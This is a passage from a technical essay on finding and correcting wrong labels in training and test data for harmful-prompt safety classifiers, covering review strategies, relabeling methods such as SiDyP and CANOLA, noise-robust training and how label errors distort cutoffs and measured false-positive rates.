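*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar review order at Cisco, which sells guardrails against such attacks. Cisco prioritizes detections and near-misses for review in proportion to their risk, novelty and potential effect on customers.

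Ambiguous examples also take longer to settle. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) assumes that people keep labeling an example until one answer has a majority, so an ambiguous example needs several reviews. Its method therefore puts clear errors first and reorders the queue after each round. This corrects the most labels for a given budget, but in safety data ambiguous examples are often near the policy line, and a developer who always leaves them until last may never reach them. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for them avoids this.

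Reviewers could label new examples instead of checking flagged ones. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes labeling 10,000 examples once, collecting two more labels for the 1,000 most suspicious, and taking the majority vote. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates when another label for an old example would be more informative than a first label for a new one. Both methods were meant for human labels. When a language model can label new text for almost nothing, a person's time is usually better spent checking labels.

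### Five treatments

| Treatment | Conditions that favor it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The text is unusable, or similar correct examples are plentiful | A refusal stored as a harmful prompt |
| Relabel | The text is useful and the policy clearly gives the other label | The frozen-program question labeled harmful |
| Rewrite the text | The generator strayed from its instruction, and the dataset needs an example with that label | The arson question labeled harmless |
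| Lower the weight or soften the label | Nobody has time to review the flag, or the policy doesn't decide the case | A question about how the nurse avoided suspicion |
| Keep | A reviewer confirms the label | The forensic question labeled harmless |

### What automatic removal takes out

Removal needs no new label, so it is easy to automate. It works well when the data is noisy and most flags are right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* tests removal in 22 noisy image settings. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22, by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing as many random images changed it by less than two points either way. In those settings, between 73% and 99.7% of the removed images had wrong labels. But only 46% of the judge's 875 flags are right, so automatic removal would discard more correctly labeled examples than mislabeled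 ones.

The 475 correct examples wouldn't be a random selection either. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 correctly labeled examples are boundary examples, and 300 of the 475 false flags fall on them. Automatic removal would delete 30% of the boundary examples but only 2% of the other correct ones. Three rounds at the same rate would leave about a third of the boundary examples. The overall noise rate would fall after every round, but the classifier would lose examples it needs to learn distinctions such as that between a forensic chemist and an arsonist.

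Shevchenko and Bruches saw a similar imbalance when they applied confident learning to their Russian sentences labeled for acceptability. They removed 1,567 examples, of which 1,289 (82%) came from the smaller "unacceptable" class.

Pairs need particular care. If the developer deletes the harmless forensic question but keeps its harmful counterpart, the classifier trains on that vocabulary with only one label. Writing a replacement or removing both is safer.

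### Who should choose the new label

Relabeling an example keeps its text in the training data, which matters most for rare categories. When there are only two labels, confirming that one is wrong also identifies the correct one, but with more labels the reviewer still has to choose a replacement. The gradient-based audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* proposes a replacement for each suspect label. Across 19 image settings, its proposals were correct for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%.

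The model that flagged an example is a poor choice for relabeling it, because any bias behind its false flags enters the data. If the judge flags correct "harmless" labels whenever a text mentions poison, and the developer accepts the judge's labels, the dataset will consistently label such texts harmful. A second run of the same judge would then raise almost no flags, down from 875. That would look like success, although the number of wrong labels would have risen from 500 to 575, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

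Relabeling with a classifier trained on the original labels tends to restore the old errors. The RVL-CDIP reviewers changed the labels of 1,166 test pages. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that LayoutLMv3, a document model trained on the uncorrected training set, predicted the old label for 75.8% of those pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A simple word-count classifier did better, at 56.8% and 34.6%, but still predicted the old label more often than the corrected one.

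Even an unbiased model's prediction shouldn't replace a label without some account of how often the labeler errs. Suppose a model gives a text a 30% probability of being harmful, and the labeler marked it harmful. The model alone would change the label. But if the labeler marks only 2% of harmless texts as harmful and catches 90% of harmful ones, Bayes' rule gives:

P(harmful | labeled harmful) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

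So the label should probably stay. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a predictor with a noise estimate in this way, and in its tests the predictor's probabilities were not enough on their own. The calculation assumes that every harmless text has the same 2% risk, but the risk may be different for a question about sarin.

A stronger, independent model can relabel examples well. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports using a frontier language model to relabel SemCor, a standard corpus for deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. When three older systems were retrained on the new labels, with nothing else changed, they gained several points on test sets that had not been relabeled. The task is very different from harm classification, where models are more likely to make the same mistakes about a policy clause.

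A more cautious rule requires more evidence to flip a label than to remove an example. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* tests removing the flagged apps, but flips a label only when every detector marks it as wrong. As with consensus filters, agreement among detectors is weaker evidence for examples close to the boundary of what the policy allows.

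### Rewriting, softening and keeping

Rewriting changes the text so that its label becomes correct. "How do investigators recognize arson, and which methods do they usually miss?" becomes harmless if the writer cuts the second half. Like HaloGuard's regenerated prompts, the new text keeps the pair intact but may be too easy to classify. Rewriting is the wrong fix when the labeler misread the policy. The policy allows an account of a Victorian poisoning, so turning it into a harmful request to match its label would remove an example of the exception for history.

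Softening replaces a label of 0 or 1 with a number in between. If an example has a soft label of 0.6 for "harmful", its loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%. Lowering an example's weight multiplies its loss by a number such as 0.3, so the example still trains the model toward its original label but has less influence. A soft label suits a case that the policy leaves undecided, much as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label does. A lower weight suits a flagged example awaiting review. Neither method corrects a consistent error. For example, 400 accounts of poisoning mislabeled "harmful" would still all train the model toward that label at a weight of 0.3.

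Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, used soft labels in a repair method called CANOLA. In each round, it blends the current label with a model's prediction:

new label = α × prediction + (1 − α) × current label

With α = 0.5 and a steady prediction of 0.10, a "harmful" label drops from 1 to 0.55 in the first round and to 0.325 in the second, when it first falls below 0.5. In one test, a small Qwen model had sorted 12,000 news articles into four topics, with 19.0% of the labels wrong. CANOLA cut the error rate to 16.3%, compared with 17.2% for a version that switched labels outright. The difference was larger on satellite images, where CANOLA's error rate was 21.2% and the other version's was 28.7%.

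Recording the decision to keep an example, along with the policy version and clause, keeps it out of the review queue in the next round. When correctly labeled examples of the same kind keep getting flagged, the dataset may need more of them.

For the 875 flags, the main choices come out like this:

| What the developer does | Examples left | Wrong labels left | Correct examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
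| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 0 |
| Removes every flagged example | 9,125 | 100 (1.1%) | 475 |
| Reverses every flagged label | 10,000 | 575 (5.8%) | 0 |
| Reviews every flag and corrects the errors | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 0 |

Removal and full review leave almost the same noise rate, so you can't tell from the noise rate which one the developer chose. The last row assumes reviewers make no mistakes. If they instead catch 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly change 2% of the correct ones, full review leaves about 150 errors.

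### Estimating the errors nobody flagged

Full review of the flags shows that 400 were right, but not how many errors the judge missed. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* states the relationship as an identity:

share flagged = noise rate × recall / precision

Here the share flagged is 8.75% and the precision is 46%, so the noise rate times the recall is 4%. The noise rate could be 5% with a recall of 80%, or 20% with a recall of 20%. Flagging few examples doesn't prove that the data is clean either. When the same paper's audit ran on text classifiers that had memorized their training labels, it flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples in all but one case, although about 40% of the labels were wrong.

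The developer therefore needs to read a random sample of the *unflagged* examples. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 9,125 and find 5 wrong labels:

- The estimated error rate is 1.0%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%.
- That corresponds to roughly 40 to 210 wrong labels among the unflagged examples, with a best estimate of 91.
- The judge found 400 errors, so it found between 400/610 and 400/440 of the total, or about 65% to 91%.

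The interval is wide because it is based on only five errors. If a developer read 2,000 examples and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to about 60 to 140 remaining errors, and the range for the share of errors already found would narrow to between 74% and 87%. The unflagged part of the original reference sample can count toward the 2,000 if nobody used it to choose the cutoff for flags.

About four of the five errors should be poisoning accounts, since those make up 80 of the 100 errors that the judge missed.

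### When to repeat, stop or regenerate

A second cycle can find errors that the first one couldn't. Cross-validation missed the 400 poisoning accounts because all their labels were wrong. After review, 320 of the labels are right and 80 are still wrong. The models now learn that such accounts are usually harmless, so cross-validation can flag the remaining 80. This only works if the developer retrains the detector between rounds. The procedure in *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) retrains the model after every batch of expert corrections, then chooses the next batch.

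Later cycles usually bring smaller improvements. In the test on news articles, Nguyen and colleagues cut the error rate from 19.0% to 17.5% in one automatic round and to 15.8% after ten, with little improvement after that. In a reviewed dataset, the developer can use the number of readings per error to help decide when to stop. The first queue took about two readings to find each error. If only 12 of the 300 flags in a second queue are real errors, each error takes 25 readings to find, and random reading of the unflagged examples takes about 100. The developer can stop when finding an error takes more effort than fixing it is worth and the upper end of the interval for remaining errors is below the chosen target.

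That target depends on what the data is for. Swanda and colleagues argue that the error rate on benign labels must be lower than the false-positive rate the developer wants. This clearly applies to data used to set the blocking threshold. If 1% of the prompts labeled benign are really harmful, a perfect classifier appears to have a false-positive rate of 1%, and a developer aiming for 0.5% would loosen the threshold and let harmful prompts through. Training data can probably tolerate a higher rate of scattered errors, but not a whole topic with the wrong label.

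Sometimes it is better to stop reviewing and fix the source. Suppose reviewers read 60 of the 400 examples in a category and find 30 wrong. Reading the other 340 would take about 11 hours, and the same fault would return the next time the pipeline ran. The right repair depends on the cause:

- If the clause supports two readings, the policy's owner should amend it, and every affected example needs a new label.
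- If the clause is clear but the labeler ignores part of it, the developer can change the labeling prompt and relabel the same texts.
- If the texts don't match their instructions, the developer should correct the generation prompt and regenerate the category, deleting the old translations and paraphrases too.

Reviewers at Cisco check whether a detection error comes from the model or from the labeling criteria, and use the patterns they find to adjust the labeling instructions and the list of threats. After the prompt for a category is changed, the category needs a new random sample, because the new prompt can introduce new errors.

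### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer can change how the classifier learns from the labels instead of cleaning them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews several types of methods for doing this, including loss correction, noise-tolerant losses and sample selection.

Loss correction uses the error rates a (harmless texts labeled harmful) and b (harmful texts labeled harmless). The model predicts a probability p that the text is truly harmful, and a formula converts it into the probability that the labeler would *call* it harmful:

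P(labeled harmful) = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Training compares this second probability with the given label. The model can then assign a high probability to a text being harmless even when its label is "harmful", because training allows for the labeler's expected mistakes. The reference sample provides estimates of a and b.

A noise-tolerant loss limits how much any badly fitting example can influence training, without estimating the error rates. For example, generalized cross-entropy replaces the usual −ln p with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability of the given label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. At p = 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives 1.4, which is close to its maximum.

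The next table shows how strongly each example pulls the model toward its label, relative to ordinary cross-entropy, with a = 0.02, b = 0.10 and q = 0.7:

| Example, labeled harmful | Probability of the given label | Loss correction | Generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a frozen program (wrong) | 0.01 | 31% | 4% |
| Evading a supplier's order screening (correct) | 0.30 | 93% | 43% |
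| A plain request for a nerve-agent recipe (correct) | 0.95 | 98% | 96% |

Generalized cross-entropy nearly ignores the wrong label, but it halves the influence of a correct label from a rare category. Loss correction reduces the influence of both labels less, but it assumes class-conditional noise, so it does little about consistent labeler errors.

Sample selection trains mainly on examples with a low loss. In co-teaching, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on. DivideMix treats the high-loss examples as unlabeled and guesses new labels for them. Both methods favor easy examples, so they can reject correct labels on boundary examples, as automatic removal can.

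Nguyen and colleagues compared several of these methods with CANOLA on two text datasets that Qwen had labeled. The scores are macro F1 on clean test labels:

| Training method | News topics (19% of labels wrong) | Yahoo questions (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.6 | 58.6 |
| Noise-tolerant loss (symmetric cross-entropy) | 78.4 | 57.7 |
| Co-teaching | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| DivideMix | 80.0 | 57.8 |
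| CANOLA's corrected labels | 82.3 | 60.0 |

No robust method beat ordinary training by more than 1.4 points, and co-teaching lost ten points on the news articles. CANOLA did best on both datasets, but its inventors ran the comparison. When a conventional classifier had labeled the Yahoo questions instead, DivideMix scored 58.9 and CANOLA 56.7, so cleaning isn't always better. Random noise may also make robust methods look better than they are. Research reviewed in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that BERT is robust to artificial label noise but much less so to realistic errors that depend on the text.

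### SiDyP, a method for language-model labels

In May 2025, Ye, Zhang and colleagues introduced SiDyP, a method for training on labels from language models, in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They first examined the errors in such labels using SemEval, a dataset in which each sentence expresses one of nine relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect. Llama-3-70B mislabeled about half of the sentences, and they compared its errors with artificial noise at the same overall rate.

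Symmetric noise affected all nine relations about equally and spread the wrong labels evenly. Llama's accuracy varied much more from one relation to another, and its wrong labels reflected connections between the relations. GPT-4's errors had a similar pattern. These error tables cover only one dataset, but one would expect a similar pattern with policy categories, since a labeler is more likely to confuse fraud with cybercrime than with self-harm. If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", there are no related classes to confuse, so any pattern has to be in which topics are mislabeled.

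SiDyP works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the given labels and record how each text's embedding moves during training.
2. Set aside the texts whose embeddings stay far from others with their label. The developer's estimate of the noise rate determines how many.
3. Find each text's nearest neighbors among the remaining, more trusted texts, and use their labels as candidates. If one candidate is dominant, treat it as the true label. Otherwise keep several candidates with weights.
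4. Train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random numbers into a label step by step, given the text and its noisy label. It starts with the certain cases. For the others, it gives more weight to the candidates that match its own predictions.
5. For a new text, combine BERT's prediction of the noisy label with the diffusion model's estimate of the true label behind it.

Ye and colleagues report that SiDyP beat ordinary BERT training by an average of 7.21 percentage points when the labeler's prompt contained no examples, and by 7.30 when it did. The results for Llama-3-70B without examples were:

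| Task (number of labels) | Llama's own accuracy | BERT trained on its labels | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial claims (2) | 89.9% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Type of question (6) | 81.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Relations between nouns (9) | 47.5% | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Forum topics (20) | 74.0% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

The averages depend heavily on SemEval, which accounts for five of the eight settings without examples in the prompt and has gains of 8.0 to 12.7 points. On financial claims, the only task with two labels, the gains were 3.1 points without examples and 0.9 with them. On forum topics, SiDyP remained less accurate than Llama itself. None of the four tasks involves safety.

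Nguyen and colleagues later got much worse results from SiDyP when they compared it with CANOLA. On the news articles labeled by Qwen, it raised the share of wrong labels from 19.0% to 29.9%, and its own classifier scored 62.1, more than 16 points below ordinary training. It also slightly increased the errors in the Yahoo labels, but reduced them in all three image datasets that a Qwen model had labeled. Poor tuning could explain some of the difference, because SiDyP has many settings and Ye and colleagues tuned them separately for their own tasks. A developer would need to check SiDyP's output against the reference sample before relying on it for a safety dataset.

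SiDyP can also miss consistent labeling errors, as other neighbor methods can. If every historical account of a poisoning is mislabeled "harmful", "harmless" may never become a candidate label.

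## How much the remaining label errors harm the classifier

In the running example, full review reduces the number of wrong labels from 500 in 10,000 to between 100 and 150. Whether the remaining errors are worth finding and correcting depends mostly on how they are spread across subjects. A classifier can learn the right rule from data with many scattered errors, but a hundred wrong labels on one subject can teach it the wrong rule for that subject.

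### How random errors shift the cutoff

Start with class-conditional noise, where a and b are the labeler's error rates on harmless and harmful texts. Let p be the true probability that a text is harmful, given everything the model can tell about it. A classifier trained on the given labels learns the probability that the *labeler* would call the text harmful, which is the formula that loss correction uses:

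q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If the classifier blocks a text when q is above 0.5, solving for p gives the cutoff it really applies:

true cutoff = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.15, the true cutoff is p = 0.58. Suppose the classifier can't tell 1,000 texts apart, and 550 of them are harmful. The labeler marks about 468 of those 550 as harmful, plus 9 of the 450 harmless ones, so 47.7% of the group has a harmful label. The classifier therefore lets all 1,000 through, although most are harmful. Decisions on clear cases don't change, because a text with p = 0.99 gets a q of 0.84 and one with p = 0.01 gets a q of 0.03. The label errors change decisions only for texts with p between 0.50 and 0.58, and many classifiers probably see few of those.

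*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) analyzes class-conditional noise in binary classification. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the analysis to error rates that vary from text to text.

Under symmetric noise below 50%, a equals b and the true cutoff stays at exactly 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that this holds for no other cutoff, which matters because developers often choose a different one:

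| Cutoff on the classifier's output | True cutoff if a = 0.02, b = 0.15 | True cutoff if a = b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | Blocks everything |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing |

The extreme rows follow from the formula. With 10% symmetric noise, q never goes below 0.10 or above 0.90, whatever the text.

All of this assumes that the classifier has enough training data and is flexible enough to learn q accurately, that a + b is below 1, and that all texts in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled.

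### When a new cutoff is enough

As long as a + b is below 1, q rises whenever p does, so the noise changes the scores but not the order of the texts. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, points out that the ideal classifiers for noisy and clean labels then have the same ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every cutoff. The developer only has to choose the cutoff again, using correctly labeled examples. A reference sample of 400 is enough for a rough choice but not for a strict one, because if 300 of its examples are harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to only three of them.

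A new cutoff can't fix errors that concentrate on one kind of text. For a clearly harmless text, p is 0, so q is the error rate for texts of that kind. The labeler in the earlier example marks 30% of harmless poison-treatment questions as harmful, so all such questions score 0.30. A cutoff of 0.5 lets them through, but a cutoff of 0.2 blocks them all. If the labeler marked all of them as harmful, they would score 1.0 and no cutoff would help.

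The same reasoning applies to harmful texts, where the score is 1 minus the local error rate. The cutoff partly determines which label errors matter. For example, a developer who wants very few false positives might block only texts that score above 0.9. If 15% of the labels for one kind of harmful request are wrong, requests of that kind all score 0.85, and the classifier lets them all through.

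Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking is also preserved under a broader pattern, in which errors become more common as texts get closer to the boundary between the classes. This pattern fits a labeler who struggles with hard cases, but not one who misreads a clause and mislabels clear ones.

### Why noisy labels need more data

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey chapter still in preprint, explains why learning from randomly flipped labels works at all. If a share η of labels is flipped at random, a classifier with a true error rate of r disagrees with the given labels at a rate of:

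η + (1 − 2η)r

With 20% label noise, a classifier with 4% errors disagrees with 22.4% of the labels and one with 6% errors disagrees with 23.6%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, telling the two apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as it would with clean labels, where η is the noise rate. That factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

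Diochnos contrasts this with an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt, and gives an example in which a fairly modest amount of corruption produces a disastrous classifier. A language model that misreads the policy can make errors that are just as concentrated as an adversary's.

Memorization is a further problem when data is limited. In *Planning to Learn* (2026), an image classifier trained with cross-entropy again memorized randomly flipped labels as training went on. The paper's alternative training loss beat cross-entropy at every noise level, and on a larger image model its accuracy lead grew from 3.3 points at 10% noise to 7.3 at 50%.

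### Random flips in a safety classifier

The most direct test on a safety classifier dates from June 2026. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, introduced LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It trained for one pass over 127,465 examples from the public corpus behind GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Na then flipped a share of the training labels at random and trained again, and did the same with a smaller model, T5, which generates its verdict as text. The scores are F1, averaged over the three tasks:

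| Training labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost almost twice as much. The two models differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which of these makes a classifier resistant to noise.

These losses are small and roughly fit the formula for sample size. By that formula, a dataset with 20% noise is about as informative as 36% of the same data with clean labels, and one with 30% noise is about as informative as 16%. When Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the corpus with no flipped labels, it scored 81.43, between its scores at 20% and 30% noise. A developer with plenty of data would lose little to scattered errors, because the classifier has more examples than it needs. Training for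 a single pass over the data probably helped too, since it left little opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

The LeanGuard curve comes from a single random seed. Three runs without flipped labels averaged 82.90 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the total decline is real but the size of each step is uncertain. The "0%" row uses the corpus as published, so it still includes the corpus's original errors.

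Na's label flips were symmetric, which is the easiest kind of noise for a classifier that picks the more probable label, because the true cutoff stays at 0.5. Na nonetheless describes the result as robustness to "realistic label noise". The experiment also can't show that LeanGuard resists noise better than a reasoning classifier, because Na never trained one on flipped labels. In the nearest comparison, LeanGuard with 10% of its labels flipped scored about the same as GuardReasoner's smallest model with none flipped (82.16 against 82.05).

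F1 at the default cutoff is also a poor guide to performance at the strict settings that many applications use. With the original labels, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning model. Na does not report this measure for the flipped labels. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on how the classifier ranks the few harmless texts that look most harmful, and it could fall well before the average F1 does.

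Tests like this on safety classifiers appear to be rare, but there are similar ones on other text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped labels at random for three language models learning to tell positive from negative reviews. This table shows their accuracy:

| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
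| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With up to 20% of the labels flipped, the models lose between 0.6 and 3.7 points. At 40%, Qwen2 is barely better than a coin flip, although in theory its cutoff shouldn't have moved. Limited data is a likely reason, since the formula requires 25 times as much data at that noise rate as with clean labels. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so single figures in this table can easily be off by a few points. Misspelling about a tenth of the words in the affected reviews hardly mattered. Qwen2 still scored 94.2 with typos in 40% of the training examples.

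A safety dataset that people have sampled and reviewed should have a noise rate well below 20%. These results suggest that removing the remaining errors would improve the classifier by a point or two at most if those errors were random.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A language model's errors aren't random, though, and there is less evidence on how much patterned errors harm a classifier. As noted earlier, realistic errors harm BERT much more than random ones do. Ye and colleagues' tests of SiDyP suggest the same, since BERT trained on Llama's labels ended up about as accurate as Llama. If Llama's errors had been random, training should have averaged many of them out, as it did for LeanGuard.

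In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained BERT models to imitate the human toxicity labels in Civil Comments, stopping early so that the models would make a fair number of mistakes. They used these models to label 878,620 new comments and kept the human labels on another 46,232. The models' labels were more biased than the human ones for comments that mention groups defined by race, religion, sexuality or gender.

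They then compared several ways of training a toxicity classifier on this mixture. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one:

- Training on the human labels alone, which were 5% of the data, gave an AUC of 94.2% to 94.3%.
- Training on all the labels without distinguishing them gave about the same.
- Training on all the labels with a separate output for each kind gave 94.7%.
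- Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the human ones gave 94.9%.

Adding nearly 900,000 synthetic labels to 46,000 human ones did not improve the classifier when it treated both kinds alike. It improved by less than a point when it had a separate output for each kind or finished its training on the human labels. The gain from fine-tuning on the human labels fell from 0.6 points to 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues used better synthetic labels, which agreed with 95.5% of the human labels instead of 95%.

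Every classifier in the study was biased against comments that mention identity groups, regardless of its AUC. Given two non-toxic comments, one that mentions any of 13 identity groups and one that doesn't, the classifiers rated the first as more toxic between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. An unbiased classifier would do so half the time. Fine-tuning on human labels, which gave the best accuracy, didn't reduce the bias.

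The classifier trained only on human labels was almost as biased, scoring at most half a point better on this measure. Most of the bias must therefore have come from the human labels, the comments themselves or BERT's pretraining, rather than the synthetic labels. If the people who label a developer's reference sample make the same mistake as the labeling model, training on their labels won't remove it. These errors came from BERT, not a current language model reading a policy, and Nanda and colleagues caution against extending their results to other settings.

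### Damage that averages hide

HaloGuard's policy has 2,940 subcategories. Suppose they all have the same number of examples and the labeler mislabels every example in one of them. The overall noise rate rises by 1/2,940, or about 0.03 percentage points. If the classifier learns the inverted rule and the test set is divided in the same way, its overall accuracy falls by at most the same amount. No published F1 score is precise enough to show that drop, but every user who asks about that subcategory gets the wrong verdict.

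If label errors affect a classifier's predictions for only one group, its overall accuracy can fall by at most that group's share of the test set. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), for example, deliberately relabeling 48 truck recordings as cars made a vehicle-sound classifier classify almost all trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

HaloGuard's average false-positive rate hides much higher rates for some languages, although wrong labels didn't cause them. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model blocks 23.9% of harmless prompts on average across languages. It blocks 16.2% for European languages and Hebrew, but 68.5% for Indic languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones. The developers attribute the high rates to too little training data near the policy's boundaries in those languages.

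Finding inverted subcategories requires test examples from every subcategory. HaloGuard's test split has 10,451 records for 2,940 subcategories, an average of fewer than four each. Five each would take 14,700. Flagging every subcategory where the classifier gets at least three of the five wrong would always catch a fully inverted one, and would catch one where the classifier is wrong half the time with 50% probability. If the classifier is normally wrong on 5% of examples, only about three subcategories would be flagged by chance.

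The test labels can't come from the labeler that made the mistake. If the same model labeled both the training and test sets, it would invert the subcategory's labels in both, and the classifier would appear to handle that subcategory correctly. Checking 14,700 labels by hand at one minute each takes about 245 hours. A developer without that much time could start with the subcategories where the policy has an exception that a labeler might overlook.

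### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in test labels don't harm the classifier directly, but they can lead a developer to choose the wrong classifier or the wrong cutoff. Let e be the share of test items labeled harmless that are truly harmful, f the classifier's true false-positive rate, and r its recall on those mislabeled items. The false-positive rate that the developer measures is:

(1 − e)f + er

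If a fraction e of the test examples labeled benign are actually harmful, even a perfect classifier appears to have a false-positive rate of e. A test set with e = 1% therefore can't verify a target of 0.1%. The same problem affects the labels used to set a blocking threshold.

The comparison between classifiers can also come out backward:

| | True false-positive rate | Recall | Measured false-positive rate |
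|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1% | 95% | 1.05% |
| Classifier B | 0.3% | 60% | 0.90% |

Classifier A catches more harmful texts than classifier B and blocks fewer harmless ones. But B appears to block fewer harmless texts, because some harmful texts are mislabeled as harmless and blocking them is counted as an error. B misses more of these texts, so it is charged with fewer errors.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate falls even more. If the classifier scores the mislabeled items like other harmful texts, catching a share r of harmful texts produces a measured false-positive rate of at least e × r. With e = 1%, recall can't exceed 50% at a measured false-positive rate of 0.5%, or 10% at a rate of 0.1%, however good the classifier is.

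Correcting the false positive rate for label errors takes relatively little work, because every false positive is by definition an item the classifier flagged. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items labeled harmless, of which 100 are truly harmful, and Classifier A flags about 105 of the 10,000. Reviewers who read those 105 would find that 95 are mislabeled and 10 are real false positives, which gives a rate of 10 in 9,900. The Wilson interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.19%, so confirming a rate below 0.1% would take a larger set. Reviewers should also read some unflagged items in the same batch, without knowing which are which, so that they don't learn to agree with the classifier.

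Test labels need correcting before training labels, because matching errors in the two sets can make cleaning appear to reduce accuracy. In the running example, the labeler wrongly marked 400 of 10,000 examples as harmful, all of them historical accounts of poisonings. Suppose the same labeler also labeled the test set and made the same error at the same rate. A classifier trained on the original labels matches the incorrect test labels on all these accounts, so they count as correct answers. After the developer corrects only the training labels, the new classifier classifies the accounts as harmless, and its measured accuracy falls by four points.

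Published gains from cleaning are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Zhu and colleagues gained only 0.4 to 1.1 points on conversation data in their fairer test. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* flipped the labels that all three of its detectors flagged, and the AUC went from 0.7941 to 0.7935. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a small gain, which disappeared once the researchers fixed a leak involving the validation data. The AUC alone doesn't show whether the flags were wrong, the errors didn't matter, or similar errors in the test set hid a real improvement.

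### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 failures and blamed wrong benchmark labels for about half of them. They blamed the label in 77% of the cases where the classifier allowed a prompt labeled harmful, but in only 3% of the cases where it blocked a prompt labeled safe. The "harmful" prompts that they judged safe include "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination".

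*HaloGuard 1.0* then recalculates the scores with the corrected labels:

| | F1 | False-positive rate | Share of harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, benchmark labels | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Smaller model, corrected labels | 95.3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Larger model, benchmark labels | 92.1 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Larger model, corrected labels | 95.9 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

It is believable that the label errors lean toward marking harmless prompts as unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues also found such errors in public benchmarks, and a cautious annotator would tend to make them. But the developers were judging their own model by their own constitution, and the joke about men could rightly be labeled harmful under a benchmark rule against demeaning humor.

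The bigger problem is that the review covered only the classifier's failures. If the benchmark wrongly labels a prompt harmful and the classifier also calls it harmful, the result counts as a success and nobody rereads the prompt. For example, an invented test set has 1,000 prompts labeled harmful, of which 100 are really harmless, and 2,000 correctly labeled harmless. The classifier misses 30 of the 900 truly harmful prompts. It passes 60 of the 100 mislabeled prompts and blocks the other 40. It also blocks 80 of the 2,000 prompts correctly labeled harmless.

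| Labels used | Harmful prompts missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark labels | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Corrected only where the classifier failed | 30 of 940 (3.2%) | 80 of 2,060 (3.9%) |
| All corrected | 30 of 900 (3.3%) | 120 of 2,100 (5.7%) |

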